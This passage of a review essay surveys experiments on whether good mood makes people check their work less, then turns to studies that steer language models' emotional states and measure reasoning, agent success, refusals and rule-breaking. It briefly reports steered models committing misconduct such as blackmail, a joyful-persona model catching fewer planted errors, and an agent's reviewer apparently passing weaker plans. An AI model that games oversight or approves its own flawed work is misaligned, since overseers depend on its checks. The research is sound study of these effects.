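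Happy participants did better on the remote associates test but were slower to identify the middle letter when the letters around it differed. In the neutral and sad states, mismatched letters slowed people less the further they were from the middle, but in the happy state even distant ones slowed people down. Music by itself does not explain this, because the sad participants had listened to music too.

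Anderson told Scientific American that in a good mood "you actually get more access to things you would normally ignore". On this explanation, the same looser filter lets in both the unusual word associations that help and the irrelevant letters that hinder, so people could not get the benefit without the drawback.

The distraction effect has not replicated well. Bruyneel and colleagues repeated part of the letter task in 2013 and found no sign that good mood widened attention. They then induced good mood more naturally, by giving people good news about their performance on a stressful task, and again mood did not change how much the neighbouring letters interfered. *The Role of Affect in Attentional Functioning for Younger and Older Adults* also reports no effect of positive affect on this kind of interference and lists three earlier studies with the same result. However, this paper did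 not vary the distance between the letters, and the effect Rowe's team found depended on that distance.

Bendall and Thompson ran a more lifelike test of the broadening claim. They showed 51 people sets of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs, and after each set had them search everyday scenes for an item that kept vanishing and reappearing. If good mood broadens attention, people in a good mood should spot changes near the edge sooner without getting slower at the centre. People took about 10.8 seconds to find a change at the centre and 11.7 seconds at the edge, and mood affected neither their speed nor their accuracy. The pleasant photographs clearly raised positive mood at first, from 22 to 31 on a scale from 10 to 50, but the researchers did not measure mood again after the search, so the effect may have worn off. As far as it goes, the result counts against the idea that good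 mood makes people careless as well as the idea that it broadens attention, since happy people were no worse at a slow search for a missing detail.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether the benefit and the cost have the same source. Phaf (2015), in *Attention and positive affect*, proposes that good mood makes attention move faster between the letters rather than spread over more of them. In Phaf's version of the task, the distracting letters flashed up before the target, and a mask then covered them. These letters interfered more with people in a bad mood than with people in a good one. This is the opposite of the usual result and is hard to explain by a wider field of attention.

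In the first experiment of *Low Arousing Positive Affect Broadens Visual Attention and Alters the Thought-Action Repertoire*, Jäger and Rüsseler (2016) directly broadened or narrowed the visual attention of 72 people without trying to change their mood. This did not change the range of things participants felt like doing. Broader visual attention therefore does not seem to broaden thinking by itself, and a good mood could in principle broaden one without the other.

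### Less perseveration, more distractibility

Dreisbach and Goschke (2004), in *How Positive Affect Modulates Cognitive Control*, designed a task in which the same tendency should help in one condition and hurt in the other. Participants saw two letters or two digits at once, in different colours. They had to classify the one in the target colour, for instance as a vowel or a consonant, and ignore the other. After 40 trials the colours changed in one of two ways:

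| | Respond to | Ignore | Effect of pleasant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Red | Blue | No reliable difference |
| Change to a new colour | Yellow | Red | Slowdown almost disappears |
| Change to the ignored colour | Blue | Yellow | Slowdown grows |

People who keep looking at red after the target becomes yellow are persevering with an outdated rule. When the target becomes blue instead, the unfamiliar yellow character can distract them. In a first experiment with 18 students and no pictures, both changes slowed people down.

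In the second experiment, 32 students saw a photograph for a quarter of a second before every trial. Half saw pleasant photographs and half neutral ones. The effects in the table appeared on the harder trials, where the two characters called for different keys. Dreisbach and Goschke attribute both effects to an attraction to whatever is new, which helps when the new colour is the target and hurts when it is the distraction.

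The pleasant pictures were also more arousing than the neutral ones. In a third experiment, 17 students therefore saw unpleasant pictures rated about as arousing as the pleasant ones, and they slowed down after both changes much as the neutral group had. Arousal alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, although these students took part separately, so chance differences between the groups could have affected the result. *Positive Emotion Facilitates Cognitive Flexibility* (Wang, Chen and Yue, 2017) later confirmed the benefit with a similar task: people lost less time after a change of colour when they had seen pleasant pictures, and more when they had seen unpleasant ones.

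In Dreisbach and Goschke's experiment, distraction slowed the people who saw pleasant pictures but did not increase their errors. They made errors on 2.2 percent of trials, compared with 3.6 percent in the neutral group, and the kind of colour change made no difference to errors. They also rated their mood the same at the end as at the beginning, so the experiment shows the effect of brief pleasant reactions, not of a lasting good mood.

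Another drawback of positive affect, weaker preparation, may depend on arousal. People can use a cue to prepare for what comes next, as a driver does with a road sign. Across three experiments in *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control*, people used such cues less after pleasant pictures with low arousal, but not after pleasant pictures with high arousal. Hefer and Dreisbach (2018), in *The volatile nature of positive affect effects*, acknowledge that research on preparation has produced inconsistent results. For example, *Dissociable influences of reward motivation and positive emotion on cognitive control* reports slightly more preparation under positive affect, and suggests that another experiment may have found the opposite because its task was harder.

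If good moods really do make people prepare less, that effect and the gain in creativity may come largely from different good moods. Excited happiness increases creativity most, while calm contentment increases it less and makes people prepare less. These findings come from different tasks and different people, though, and Jäger and Rüsseler found that calm pleasant states can also broaden visual attention and change what people feel like doing. An experiment that gave excited and relaxed people both a creativity task and a cue task would test this more directly.

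## Experiments on people: good mood, error-checking and confidence

People in a good mood tend to judge by habit and first impression unless they have a reason to be careful. In several experiments, a simple reason made them careful again, so it is much less certain that a good mood makes people unable to find mistakes. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers showed people a weak argument, a tempting stereotype or a misleading question and recorded whether they fell for it. A smaller group of experiments measured how people respond to errors themselves, mostly through the brain's electrical activity, and the results contradict one another.

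### Weak arguments and strong ones

If someone finds weak arguments as convincing as strong ones, they probably haven't examined them carefully. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) used this test in *Mood and persuasion*, with 162 female students in two experiments. In the first, happy and sad students received a message that argued against their own opinion. Sad students changed their minds only when the arguments were strong. Weak and strong arguments persuaded happy students equally, and the thoughts they reported about the message showed the same pattern. When the researchers told students to pay attention to the content, the happy ones no longer responded equally to weak and strong arguments.

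The second experiment added a distracting task while the message played. Among sad students, strong arguments lost their advantage over weak ones, as expected if the distraction stopped them from thinking the arguments through. The distraction made no difference to happy students, which Bless and colleagues take as a sign that these students had not been thinking the arguments through anyway. That result alone would also fit the limited-capacity account, but the effect of the instruction in the first experiment counts against that account. Neither experiment had a neutral-mood group, so the difference between happy and sad students may have come from sadness rather than happiness.

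Unpleasant moods also differ in their effects. *Influences of happy, sad and angry moods on the processing of persuasive communication* describes an experiment in which 64 people saw strong or weak arguments for adding fluoride to drinking water, shown all at once in a diagram. The quality of the arguments mattered most to angry people, less to sad people and least to happy people. This is some evidence against the theory that certainty makes people careless, because angry people usually feel certain. It fits better with the idea that people examine an argument when something seems wrong.

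### Stereotypes and first impressions

Unlike the persuasion experiments, the experiments on stereotypes include a neutral group. *Happiness and Stereotypic Thinking in Social Judgment* (Bodenhausen, Kramer and Süsser, 1994) reports four experiments, and in each, happy people made more stereotyped judgments than people in a neutral mood. In the first, participants got into a happy mood by recalling events from their own lives. The next two tested the simpler explanations that happy memories kept intruding and used up attention, or that happiness brought an excitement that disrupted thinking. The results supported neither explanation.

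The 1994 results suggest that the pleasantness of a good mood, rather than excitement, encourages stereotyping. If excitement were the cause, contented people would judge as carefully as anyone else. However, these results concern judgments of other people, and arousal could have a different effect on a task such as proofreading.

A happy person who wrongly accuses more people may have become worse at telling the guilty from the innocent, or may tell them apart as well as before but need less evidence to accuse someone. Signal detection analysis separates these explanations by looking at correct and false accusations together. It measures sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes.

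Park and Banaji (2000) applied this to stereotypes in *Mood and heuristics*. People in a happy, neutral or sad mood saw names that sounded African American or European American and said from memory whether each belonged to a category such as criminals, politicians or basketball players. Happy people wrongly placed more names in the category that the stereotype suggested. They were worse at telling members from non-members, even if they knew the subject fairly well. They also accepted stereotypical names on less evidence. Sad people told members from non-members as well as the neutral group did, but needed more evidence to accept a name.

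The drop in sensitivity is the strongest indirect evidence that a good mood makes people less accurate, not just more willing to say yes. But it does not show that they have lost any ability, because people who do not bother to search their memory will also score low on sensitivity, even if they could do better when it mattered.

Mood affects first impressions much as it affects stereotyping. In *She just doesn't look like a philosopher…?*, Forgas (2011) had 246 people recall a happy or sad event and then read a philosophical essay with a photograph of its supposed author. Good mood increased the halo effect and bad mood removed it. The halo effect is the tendency to let one irrelevant quality, such as a person's looks, influence the judgment of everything else about them.

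### False memories and planted details

In a 2005 memory experiment by Justin Storbeck and Gerald Clore, participants heard lists such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", all related to a word not on the list, in this case "sleep". Many people later remember hearing the missing word. Sad participants made this mistake less often than happy ones, though this may not mean that happy people are worse at checking.

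Participants whose mood the researchers had not manipulated made the mistake about as readily as the happy ones, so sadness reduced the error more than happiness increased it. *Context effects in language comprehension* (Chwilla, 2022) mentions a broader claim by Clore and a colleague that several famous effects in psychology, including false memories, appear in happy people and shrink or vanish in sad ones. On that view, a mildly good mood is the normal condition in which psychologists have studied people.

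A false memory can arise because the missing word came to mind while the person was listening, or because the person failed to check, at the time of the test, whether the word had really been there. Counting false memories alone does not show which of these happened. In a second experiment, Storbeck and Clore asked participants to write down every word that had come to mind, whether or not they thought they had heard it. Sad participants still wrote the missing word less often, so the difference lay in how often the word came to mind, not in how carefully people screened their memories afterwards.

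Eyewitness experiments resemble everyday carelessness more closely. Van Berkum and colleagues list a greater openness to misleading information among the drawbacks of good mood, citing 2005 work by Joseph Forgas, Simon Laham and Patrick Vargas. In one of the three experiments in that work, the researchers staged an incident in which a stranger interrupted a lecture and argued with the lecturer in front of students. A week later they put the students in a good or bad mood and asked them questions about the incident, some of which contained false details. Students who had been happy while answering were more likely to falsely remember those details later, and a bad mood nearly eliminated the mistake. Telling people to control their mood did not help.

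Forgas has since made this part of a general argument about trust. In *Affect and Gullibility* (2025), he considers whether happiness makes people believe what others tell them, while a bad mood acts as a subtle warning. That would apply to the lecture experiment, because the students had no reason to doubt the person who gave them the false details. The experiment would then have measured trust in other people's statements, which is not quite the same as checking one's own.

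### When people have a reason to be careful

In their fourth experiment, Bodenhausen, Kramer and Süsser told some participants that they would have to account for their judgments. Happy people who expected this were no more prone to stereotypes than anyone else, so their good mood had not removed their ability to judge carefully. Together with the instruction in Bless and colleagues' experiment, this result is the main evidence for Schwarz's (2002) view that a good mood changes only what people do by default.

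Stroessner and colleagues (2005), in *Positive Mood and the Perception of Variability Within and Between Groups*, note that good mood increases the use of stereotypes particularly when nothing signals that people should avoid them. The facts of the case can provide that signal, even without an instruction. Mantel and colleagues describe an experiment in which happy people set a stereotype aside when they received specific information that contradicted it, but relied on it when the information was irrelevant.

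That last finding makes the others less reassuring. A contradiction will make a happy reader more careful, but many mistakes don't contradict anything obvious. In the experiments where an instruction or accountability worked, participants knew about it before they made their judgment, which is no help to someone who learns only afterwards that a decision mattered.

The content of the instruction also seems to matter. Asking people to attend to the message worked, as did making them answerable for their judgment, but asking eyewitnesses to control their mood did not. In the first two cases, people know what to do with the task. In the third, they have to work out how their mood is affecting them, which people may be poor at.

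### Happy people who thought more carefully

Carlos Estrada, Alice Isen and Mark Young (1997) gave some physicians a small packet of candy to improve their mood, then asked all of them to think aloud while diagnosing a patient who had liver disease. Two raters who did not know who had received candy scored the transcripts. The physicians with candy considered liver disease earlier and were less likely to cling to a first idea when later facts did not fit it. They showed no sign of carelessness, such as settling on a diagnosis too soon or reasoning more superficially.

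This is one of the few experiments in which the researchers could observe checking directly, because the physicians reasoned aloud and could be heard revising an answer, as when one says "but that doesn't fit." On the evidence above, the task should also have kept happy people careful, since physicians care about diagnosis, are used to justifying their conclusions, and knew that someone was recording their reasoning. The result therefore contradicts the claim that good mood makes people careless in general, but not the claim that it makes them careless when nothing seems to be at stake.

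Mantel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments on missing product information, which involved 476 people altogether. In the first, 39 students did a word association task with either pleasant words such as "kittens" or neutral ones such as "pencil". They then read an advertisement that listed four good features of a pen and left out four others, such as whether the ink smears. On a seven-point scale, the happier students were less interested in buying the pen (3.8 against 5.0). They also rated the omitted features lower (4.3 against 5.1), but rated the listed features about the same (5.6 against 5.8).

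The happier students liked the pen less, so a good mood did not simply make everything look better. They rated the listed features normally, which suggests they did not dislike pens in general. A later experiment compared complete and incomplete descriptions and found the effect only for incomplete ones, which rules out a general drop in enthusiasm. However, the groups in the first experiment had only about twenty students each, and the researchers inferred from the product ratings that students had noticed a gap. Later experiments asked people directly whether they wanted more information, and happier people more often said they did. The effect appeared when the decision was important to the shopper, as it also was for the physicians.

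Careful thinking can sometimes make people less accurate. *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger, 2000) found that sad people were more prone to anchoring than people in a neutral mood. Anchoring happens when a number people have just considered, even an arbitrary one, shifts their estimate towards it. For example, people who have just considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles will guess a greater length than people who considered 500. A likely reason for the result is that sad people think more carefully, and someone who takes the number seriously looks for reasons why it might be right and finds some. An experiment that treats every bias as evidence of poor checking will therefore sometimes mistake the effect of more careful thinking for a lack of it.

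### The brain's response to one's own errors

The experiments described so far tested whether people accept something false from an outside source. To study how people react to their own mistakes, researchers record the brain's electrical activity during a fast, simple task that makes slips inevitable. Two signals follow a slip. The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp within about a tenth of a second of pressing the wrong button. Because it comes so quickly, researchers usually treat it as a sign of automatic error detection. The error positivity comes later, at roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds, and has more to do with becoming aware of the mistake or finding it important.

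*Positive affect modulates flexibility and evaluative control* (Van Wouwe, Band and Ridderinkhof, 2011) found a much weaker early signal in happy people. The happy group watched five-minute clips from *The Lion King* and *The Little Mermaid*, while the neutral group watched clips of street scenes. Both groups then saw letters one at a time and had to press one button for an X that followed an A, and another button for everything else. An A was usually followed by an X, so people who saw an A got ready for an X and often pressed the wrong button when another letter came. After these mistakes, the signal averaged −2.15 microvolts in the happy group and −6.87 in the neutral group.

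Van Wouwe and colleagues connect this with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. According to one theory, the early signal reflects a brief drop in dopamine when things turn out worse than expected. If a good mood raises dopamine in the relevant part of the brain, the drop may be smaller.

The difference looks large, but it came from only twenty people. The groups also differed somewhat after correct responses, so part of the gap is unrelated to errors. The happy group did slightly better on the tricky trials, getting 82 percent right against 77 percent, so its weaker signal did not come with worse performance.

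In *Modulatory effects of happy mood on performance monitoring*, Paul, Walentowska and colleagues (2017) had students vividly relive either a very happy memory or an unemotional one, usually about sport. The students repeated this every few minutes to maintain the mood. In between, they had to press a key quickly when a shape turned green but hold back when it turned orange or changed form. With 22 students in each group, the early signal did not differ reliably between groups, but the later one was smaller in the happy group. Paul and colleagues conclude that happy people detect their errors as usual but attach less importance to them.

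If that is right, the step at risk is between noticing a mistake and caring enough to act on it. But the behavioural results don't support this. Both groups made the same number of errors and slowed down equally after an error, as people do when they become more careful. The statistical test for a difference specific to errors also only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.049).

In contrast, *Funny kittens* (Nigbur and Ullsperger, 2020) found that both signals were larger after short clips of people and animals in funny mishaps than after neutral clips. The task required people to ignore distracting symbols around a target. Error rates did not change overall, but after a mistake the symbols interfered more with people who had seen the funny clips.

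| | How researchers raised mood | Early signal | Later signal | Performance in the happy condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Wouwe and colleagues | Disney film clips | Smaller | Not reported | Slightly better on the trials that caught people out |
| Paul and colleagues | Reliving a happy memory | No reliable difference | Smaller | No difference |
| Nigbur and Ullsperger | Short funny clips | Larger | Larger | Same error rate; more interference after errors |

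Other experiments are inconclusive. *Emotional enhancement of error detection* cites one study in which pleasant pictures enlarged the early signal and another in which unpleasant pictures did. *Post-error Brain Activity Correlates With Incidental Memory for Negative Words* reports the same early signal whether people were responding to emotional or neutral words. These methods produce brief reactions more than lasting moods, so the results may be irrelevant to the question.

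Paul and colleagues suspect that the experiments disagree because they created a good mood in different ways. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own laboratory had earlier used the same memory exercise with a learning task and found a larger early signal. The task probably matters too. With twenty to fifty people per experiment, chance could also explain much of the disagreement.

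A more basic problem is that nobody knows how large the signal should be. It is larger than usual in people with anxiety, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, yet people who check things compulsively are no better at checking than everyone else. A smaller signal in a happy person could therefore mean that error-checking has weakened or that an excessive response has subsided. Only behaviour can show which, and good mood barely changed behaviour in these experiments.

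### Grammatical errors

Other experiments, closer to proofreading, recorded the brain's response to mistakes in a text. When readers reach a verb that does not agree with its subject, as in "the boys turns", the voltage over the back of the head rises about 600 milliseconds later. Researchers call this rise the P600 and measure its size as the difference in voltage between incorrect and correct sentences.

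Chwilla reviews several of these experiments from her laboratory in the Netherlands. In the first, people watched clips from either the cheerful film *Happy Feet* or the wartime drama *Sophie's Choice*, then read sentences with and without agreement errors. Happy readers showed a strong P600 to the errors, while sad readers showed a much weaker one.

Chwilla interprets the result as a sign that happy readers are more surprised by errors, not that they are better at catching them. Readers nearly always expect a sentence to be grammatical. According to the theory Chwilla uses, when what they see conflicts with a strong expectation, they go back to check that they read it correctly, and the P600 reflects this second look. Happy readers rely more on expectations, so an error conflicts more strongly with what they expect.

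Her laboratory tested this with sentences that were grammatical but absurd, such as one about a fox that hunted the poachers. Grammatical errors could not explain a response to these sentences, yet happy readers again showed a P600 and sad readers again showed none. In an earlier experiment, telling readers to concentrate on sentence structure and not be misled by the odd meanings had greatly reduced the response, so a larger P600 can go with shallower reading.

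Sad readers may also have been paying less attention because they were still thinking about the film. Verhees, Chwilla and colleagues (2015) examined this in *Contributions of emotional state and attention to the processing of syntactic agreement errors* by giving 32 women two tasks. The women judged whether each sentence was grammatical in one task and looked for a word in a different letter size in the other. The P600 was larger in happy women than in sad ones only when they were judging grammar. Attention therefore affects the result, and Verhees and colleagues advise researchers to control for it.

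The two groups did about equally well on the grammar task itself. Happy women misjudged 7.3 percent of the incorrect sentences and sad women 8.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers outside that laboratory have not found the same thing. Van Berkum and colleagues used clips from the same two films and tested 32 women in each mood, about a week apart. Testing each woman twice removed differences between people, which the other experiments could not do. The P600 was the same size in both moods, even among the sixteen women whose mood had changed most. In a third study, described by Verhees and colleagues, people read an emotional paragraph before each test sentence. Their P600 did not change either, but they made more errors and answered more slowly after happy paragraphs than after sad ones. This is the only one of these experiments in which happy readers did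 worse at judging the sentences, and the paragraphs may have been too short to change anyone's mood.

None of the experiments with films had a neutral group, so even the effects they found may come from sadness rather than happiness. If Chwilla's account is correct, happy readers do look again when a text breaks their expectations. An experiment that uses obvious grammar errors therefore cannot show whether happy readers miss errors that look normal, which Bless's theory predicts they will.

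### Confidence

Fewer experiments have tested whether happy people know how likely they are to be wrong. Bodenhausen and colleagues suggest that a good mood may make people confident in their first assessment when they have no incentive to be accurate, in which case they would both check less and feel more certain.

Philipp Koellinger and Theresa Treffers tested the second part in 2015. They gave some participants an unexpected gift and paid people according to how accurately they judged their own performance. Participants who received no gift were well calibrated on average, while those who received only the gift were overconfident. A third group received the gift but also answered questions about how they felt and why, and they were as well calibrated as the group without a gift.

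Those questions are an easy countermeasure, and their effect supports the theory that people mistake a good mood for information about the task. Once participants had connected their mood with the gift, they apparently stopped treating the mood as evidence that they had done well. Unlike the explanations of mood in Schwarz and Clore's 1983 experiments, the questions worked on happy people, perhaps because Koellinger and Treffers made participants work out the cause for themselves. The payment gave everyone a reason to be accurate, but the happy participants were still overconfident. So an incentive may not correct confidence as easily as accountability corrected stereotyping, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

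John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee had also linked positive affect to overconfidence in a laboratory study the year before. The two studies' similar results are reasonable early evidence, but neither study shows how long the effect lasts or whether it persists after people receive feedback.

People often cite depressive realism as further support. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson claimed in a 1979 study that mildly depressed people judge their own influence on events accurately, while everyone else overestimates it. In their task, participants chose whether to press a button, watched whether a light came on, and estimated how much control they had over the light. In 2022, Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated this kind of task with about 380 people, some recruited online and some at a university, and added a test of overconfidence. They had published their plan for the study before collecting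 the data. People with more depressive symptoms were no more accurate about their control and no less overconfident.

The failure removes an indirect argument. Depression lasts for weeks or months and affects sleep, energy and concentration, whereas the experiments in this section create a mild mood for half an hour. People without depression are also not necessarily in a good mood. Dev and colleagues did not test whether a pleasant surprise makes people overconfident, so Koellinger and Treffers's result should be judged on its own evidence.

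### How well the results have held up

The best supported of these findings is that happy people rely more on stereotypes and first impressions. Several research groups have found this using different tasks and different ways of creating a good mood, and some compared happy people with a neutral group. In two separate experiments, the effect disappeared when people had a reason to take care. That is good evidence that a good mood changes what people do by default, and evidence against a general loss of the ability to check. Park and Banaji's result on sensitivity is the main reason not to rule out such a loss. Repeating their experiment with participants who expect to justify their answers would show whether the sensitivity comes back.

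The size of the shift is unclear. Gasper and Spencer review this research but do not calculate an average effect, whereas Baas and colleagues did so for creativity. Most of the key experiments were done between 1990 and 2005, before preregistration was common in psychology, when researchers could more easily try several analyses and publish the one that worked. Two preregistered studies of related claims, one by Dev and colleagues on depressive realism and one by Goodhew and colleagues on pleasant pictures and the breadth of attention, have since failed to find the expected effect. Neither tested whether happy people check less, but both give reason to expect that the older effects would shrink in a larger, stricter test.

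The experiments also didn't test the most ordinary kind of checking, in which people finish a piece of work and then decide whether to go back over it. The brain recordings capture reactions that last less than a second, and people give only a single answer in the judgment tasks. An experimenter could have happy and neutral people do a page of arithmetic and hand it in whenever they liked, and record how long they spent rereading it, which errors they found and how sure they were of their other answers.

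## Emotion steering and test scores in language models

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a small language model's scores on reasoning tests by a few percent by steering it toward pleasant emotion. But an agent built on the same model completed the most tasks when they steered it slightly toward unpleasant emotion. Their study comes close to testing the whole trade-off because it measures how one steering method affects reasoning, writing, safety and agent work. A different group, whose first author is also named Sun, fitted the valence and arousal axes to Llama and Qwen models.

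### How E-STEER works

The method, E-STEER, uses valence, arousal and a third dimension, dominance, or how much in control a person feels. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but an angry person feels more in control. Each dimension runs from −10 to 10, and a setting of 0 applies no steering.

To find the directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They attached it to the 17th layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They then gave the model pairs of prompts that set the same task but assigned opposite emotions. For each dimension, they picked out the 50 features whose activity differed most and kept those that differed consistently. Translating these features back into activations gives one direction u_i of length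 one for each dimension. Steering adds all three:

h' = h + α‖h‖ Σ_i (δ_i / δ_max) u_i

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation h, δ_i is the setting for dimension i, δ_max is the largest setting, and α is the overall strength. Multiplying by ‖h‖ means that a setting of +3 pushes the activation by the same proportion of its length in a maths problem as in a story. The formula printed in the paper differs slightly and, taken literally, would push in the same direction at +3 and −3, because two minus signs cancel. The results at +3 and −3 differ, so this is probably a notation error.

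To check the settings, the researchers steered the model while it continued short stories, then used a separate program to rate the emotion in the text. The ratings followed the settings closely, with correlations of 0.98 for valence and arousal and 0.92 for dominance. But the program agrees well with human ratings only on valence (0.85, against 0.55 for arousal and 0.51 for dominance), so "arousal +3" is a less certain label than "valence +3". The features also come from prompts that told the model which emotion to have, so they may include whatever else the model does when asked to play a part.

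### Gains and costs along valence

The tests covered logic questions, programming, maths, story writing, attempts to get harmful output, and multi-step tasks for an agent. The agent had a planner, a decider that reviewed plans and chose between candidate answers, and an executor that carried out the steps. All percentages below are relative changes.

| Measure | Valence setting | Size of the difference |
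|---|---|---|
| Valid answers on reasoning tests | More at positive settings | 33.1% more than at negative settings |
| Correct answers on reasoning tests | Most at positive settings, but closer to neutral on harder tests | 3.4% more than at neutral |
| Creativity of stories | Highest at +3 | 6.5% above neutral |
| Conciseness of stories | Better at negative settings | 23.3% better than at positive settings |
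| Risk of unsafe output | Much lower at −3 | 52.7% below neutral |
| Plans the agent could carry out | Most at −3 | 33.2% more than at neutral |
| Replanning | Rarest at +6 | 23.2% less than at neutral |
| Agent tasks completed successfully | Most at −3 | 16.0% more than at neutral |

The agent results look most like the pattern in people. The share of workable plans peaked at −3 and fell on both sides, so plans were probably worse at +6 than at neutral. Yet the decider sent back the fewest plans at +6. Better planning can't explain that, which suggests that the decider became more lenient.

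But an agent can also perform better while replanning less. Along the arousal dimension, the agent replanned least at +3, where replanning fell by 46.0 percent, and its overall success was also highest there, at 16.7 percent above neutral. Some of the replans at neutral must have been unnecessary, so the number of replans doesn't measure how well an agent checks its work.

In the last step, the decider was also best at what the paper calls rational selection when the setting was mildly positive, with valence, arousal or dominance at +3. It did 42.4 percent better on average there than at negative settings. Rational selection means choosing the candidate answer in which the executor had the most confidence, which helps only if the executor's confidence is a good guide to which answer is right.

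The valence setting that scored best moved toward neutral as the reasoning tests got harder, and it was below neutral for the agent's multi-step tasks. This may be because pleasantness makes the model rely on familiar solutions, which are right more often on easy problems. Small errors also add up over many steps. The gap between the agent's success rates at its best and worst valence settings was 145.2 percent of its average success rate, about twice the gap on the single-answer reasoning tests.

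The safety result may have little to do with checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues found that unpleasant, low-arousal steering favours the words that open a refusal. In E-STEER, risk fell at valence −3 and also, by 21.7 percent, at arousal −3, as would be expected if steering simply made refusals more likely. It fell most, by 68.3 percent, at dominance +6, where the model often gave generic replies that it could not answer. A model can refuse more often without examining requests more carefully. The 52.7 percent figure also compares mild unpleasantness with neutral, so it is not direct evidence that cheerfulness makes a model less safe.

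### Stopping sooner

Sun, Li and colleagues count an answer as valid if a program can read it from the model's output within a fixed maximum length. A model that stops reasoning sooner will therefore produce more valid answers, even if it reasons no better. The researchers attribute the increase in valid answers at positive valence to more active reasoning, but they attribute the increase at extreme arousal to the model ending its reasoning too early. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the length of the reasoning at each setting, since either could produce more valid answers.

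Stopping its reasoning sooner could even raise a model's score. Suppose an unsteered model finishes 80 of 100 problems and gets 60 right, while a steered version stops sooner, finishes 90 and gets 62 right. The steered version's score is about 3 percent higher, but only 69 percent of its finished answers are right, compared with 75 percent for the unsteered model. Someone relying on those answers would see 28 wrong ones instead of 20.

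Another experiment on Qwen3-8B makes this more plausible. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents whether it is on the right track. They used conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs while trying to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". To get the direction, they subtracted the activations before a paragraph satisfies the rule from the activations after. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, steering toward "on the right track" made the model less likely to break off with words such as "wait" or "actually", and steering the other way made it more likely to. On programming problems, steering toward "on the right track" also made the model write fewer comments explaining its code.

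This direction represents expected success, not pleasantness, but the two are related. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) computed vectors for reward and punishment from models trained on a maze. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it caused excessive backtracking and uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects, and both vectors worked in models that had not been trained on the maze. If E-STEER's valence direction overlaps with these vectors, steering toward pleasantness would reduce backtracking, and more answers would fit within the limit. Whether less backtracking hurts depends on how much of it was useful.

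### The size of the gain

In one run on the logic test, Qwen3-8B got 57.5 percent right at neutral and 60.7 percent at both valence +3 and +6, an increase of 3.2 percentage points (5.6 percent in relative terms). On the same test, gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, got 54.5 percent at neutral and 57.1 percent at +3, its best setting.

These comparisons are between the best of several settings and a single neutral score. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several would usually beat neutral by a little even if steering did nothing. A fairer test would choose the setting on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. The researchers repeated their experiments on other datasets, where positive valence beat negative valence by 10.0 percent on average. This is evidence that positive and negative steering affect scores differently, but it doesn't establish that positive steering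 raises scores above those of the unsteered model.

Unpleasant steering could also lower scores just by garbling the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text steered toward joy stayed mostly coherent, with an average rating of 8.45 out of 10. Steering toward anger produced incoherent text, and about 40 percent of the recognisable tokens were swear words. The 33.1 percent difference in valid answers may partly reflect such damage at negative settings, although E-STEER's negative valence is not the same as anger.

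Steering valence can lower a model's scores far more than it raises them. On the reasoning tests, the gap between the best and worst scores across valence settings was 71.2 percent of the average, while the average gain over neutral was 3.4 percent.

### Emotion features and random ones

To test whether the emotion features mattered, Sun, Li and colleagues repeated the logic test with randomly chosen features. With the emotion features, the gap between the best and worst valence settings was 34.1 percent of the average. It shrank to 6.6 percent when they replaced half the features with random ones and to 3.4 percent when they replaced them all. The formula gives random and emotional pushes the same length, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the large swings.

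The small gain from pleasantness is less certain. Random features alone changed the logic score by 3.4 percent, the same as the average gain from positive valence across the reasoning tests. The 5.6 percent gain on the logic test is not much larger. The researchers ran this control only on the logic test, so it doesn't show whether random features would also change the agent's planning or safety.

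Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, found that random directions had much stronger effects. They steered 23 small models in decisions based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. They computed two averages over the decisions:

drift = average of |y_e − y_0| / R

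aligned drift = average of d(y_e − y_0) / R

Here y_0 is the model's neutral choice, y_e is its choice under emotion e, and R is the range of possible choices. The number d is +1 or −1 depending on which way that emotion shifts people's choices in experiments, or 0 if there is no clear expectation. Drift measures how much the model's choices change, and aligned drift measures how far they change in the same direction as people's.

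When the models reasoned step by step, random vectors changed their choices slightly more than emotion vectors did in all 23 models. For Qwen3-4B, the drift was 0.245 with random vectors and 0.239 with emotion vectors. Emotion had a small effect on the direction of the change, with an aligned drift of 0.014 for emotion vectors and 0.003 for random ones. Happiness and surprise tended to increase trust, sharing and cooperation, as they do in people. Some models shifted in the opposite direction from people in a bidding game where players keep raising their offers to avoid a loss.

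One of the two studies measured test scores and the other measured changes in choices that often have no right answer, so they don't directly contradict each other. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also found little difference between emotional and random steering in the larger Gemma 3 27B. Weak steering toward desperation reduced rule-breaking by 4.0 percentage points, and random steering of the same strength reduced it by 4.2. A version of this model that they trained to have a joyful persona caught 24.5 percent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 percent for the original.

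The evidence on test scores comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Sofroniew and colleagues steered a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but studied misconduct such as blackmail rather than performance on standard benchmarks. A stronger model might gain less from steering that helps it finish, or it might recover better from steering that harms its performance.

### The inverted U

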